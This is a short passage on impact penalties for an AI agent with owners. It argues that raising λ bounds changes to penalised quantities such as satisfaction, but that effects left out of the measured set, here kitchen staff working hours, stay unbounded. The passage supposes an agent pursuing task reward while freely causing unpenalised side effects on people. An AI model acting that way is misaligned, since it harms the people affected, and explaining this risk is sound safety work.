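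The owners could give the same agent an impact penalty in which satisfaction has a weight w. If the forecasts are exact and no plan earns more than B above the baseline in task reward, satisfaction can't change by more than B/(λw). The owners can make this limit as strict as they like by raising λ, even if w is far from the right value. But if τ leaves out the kitchen staff's working hours, no choice of λ or w limits how much the hours change.
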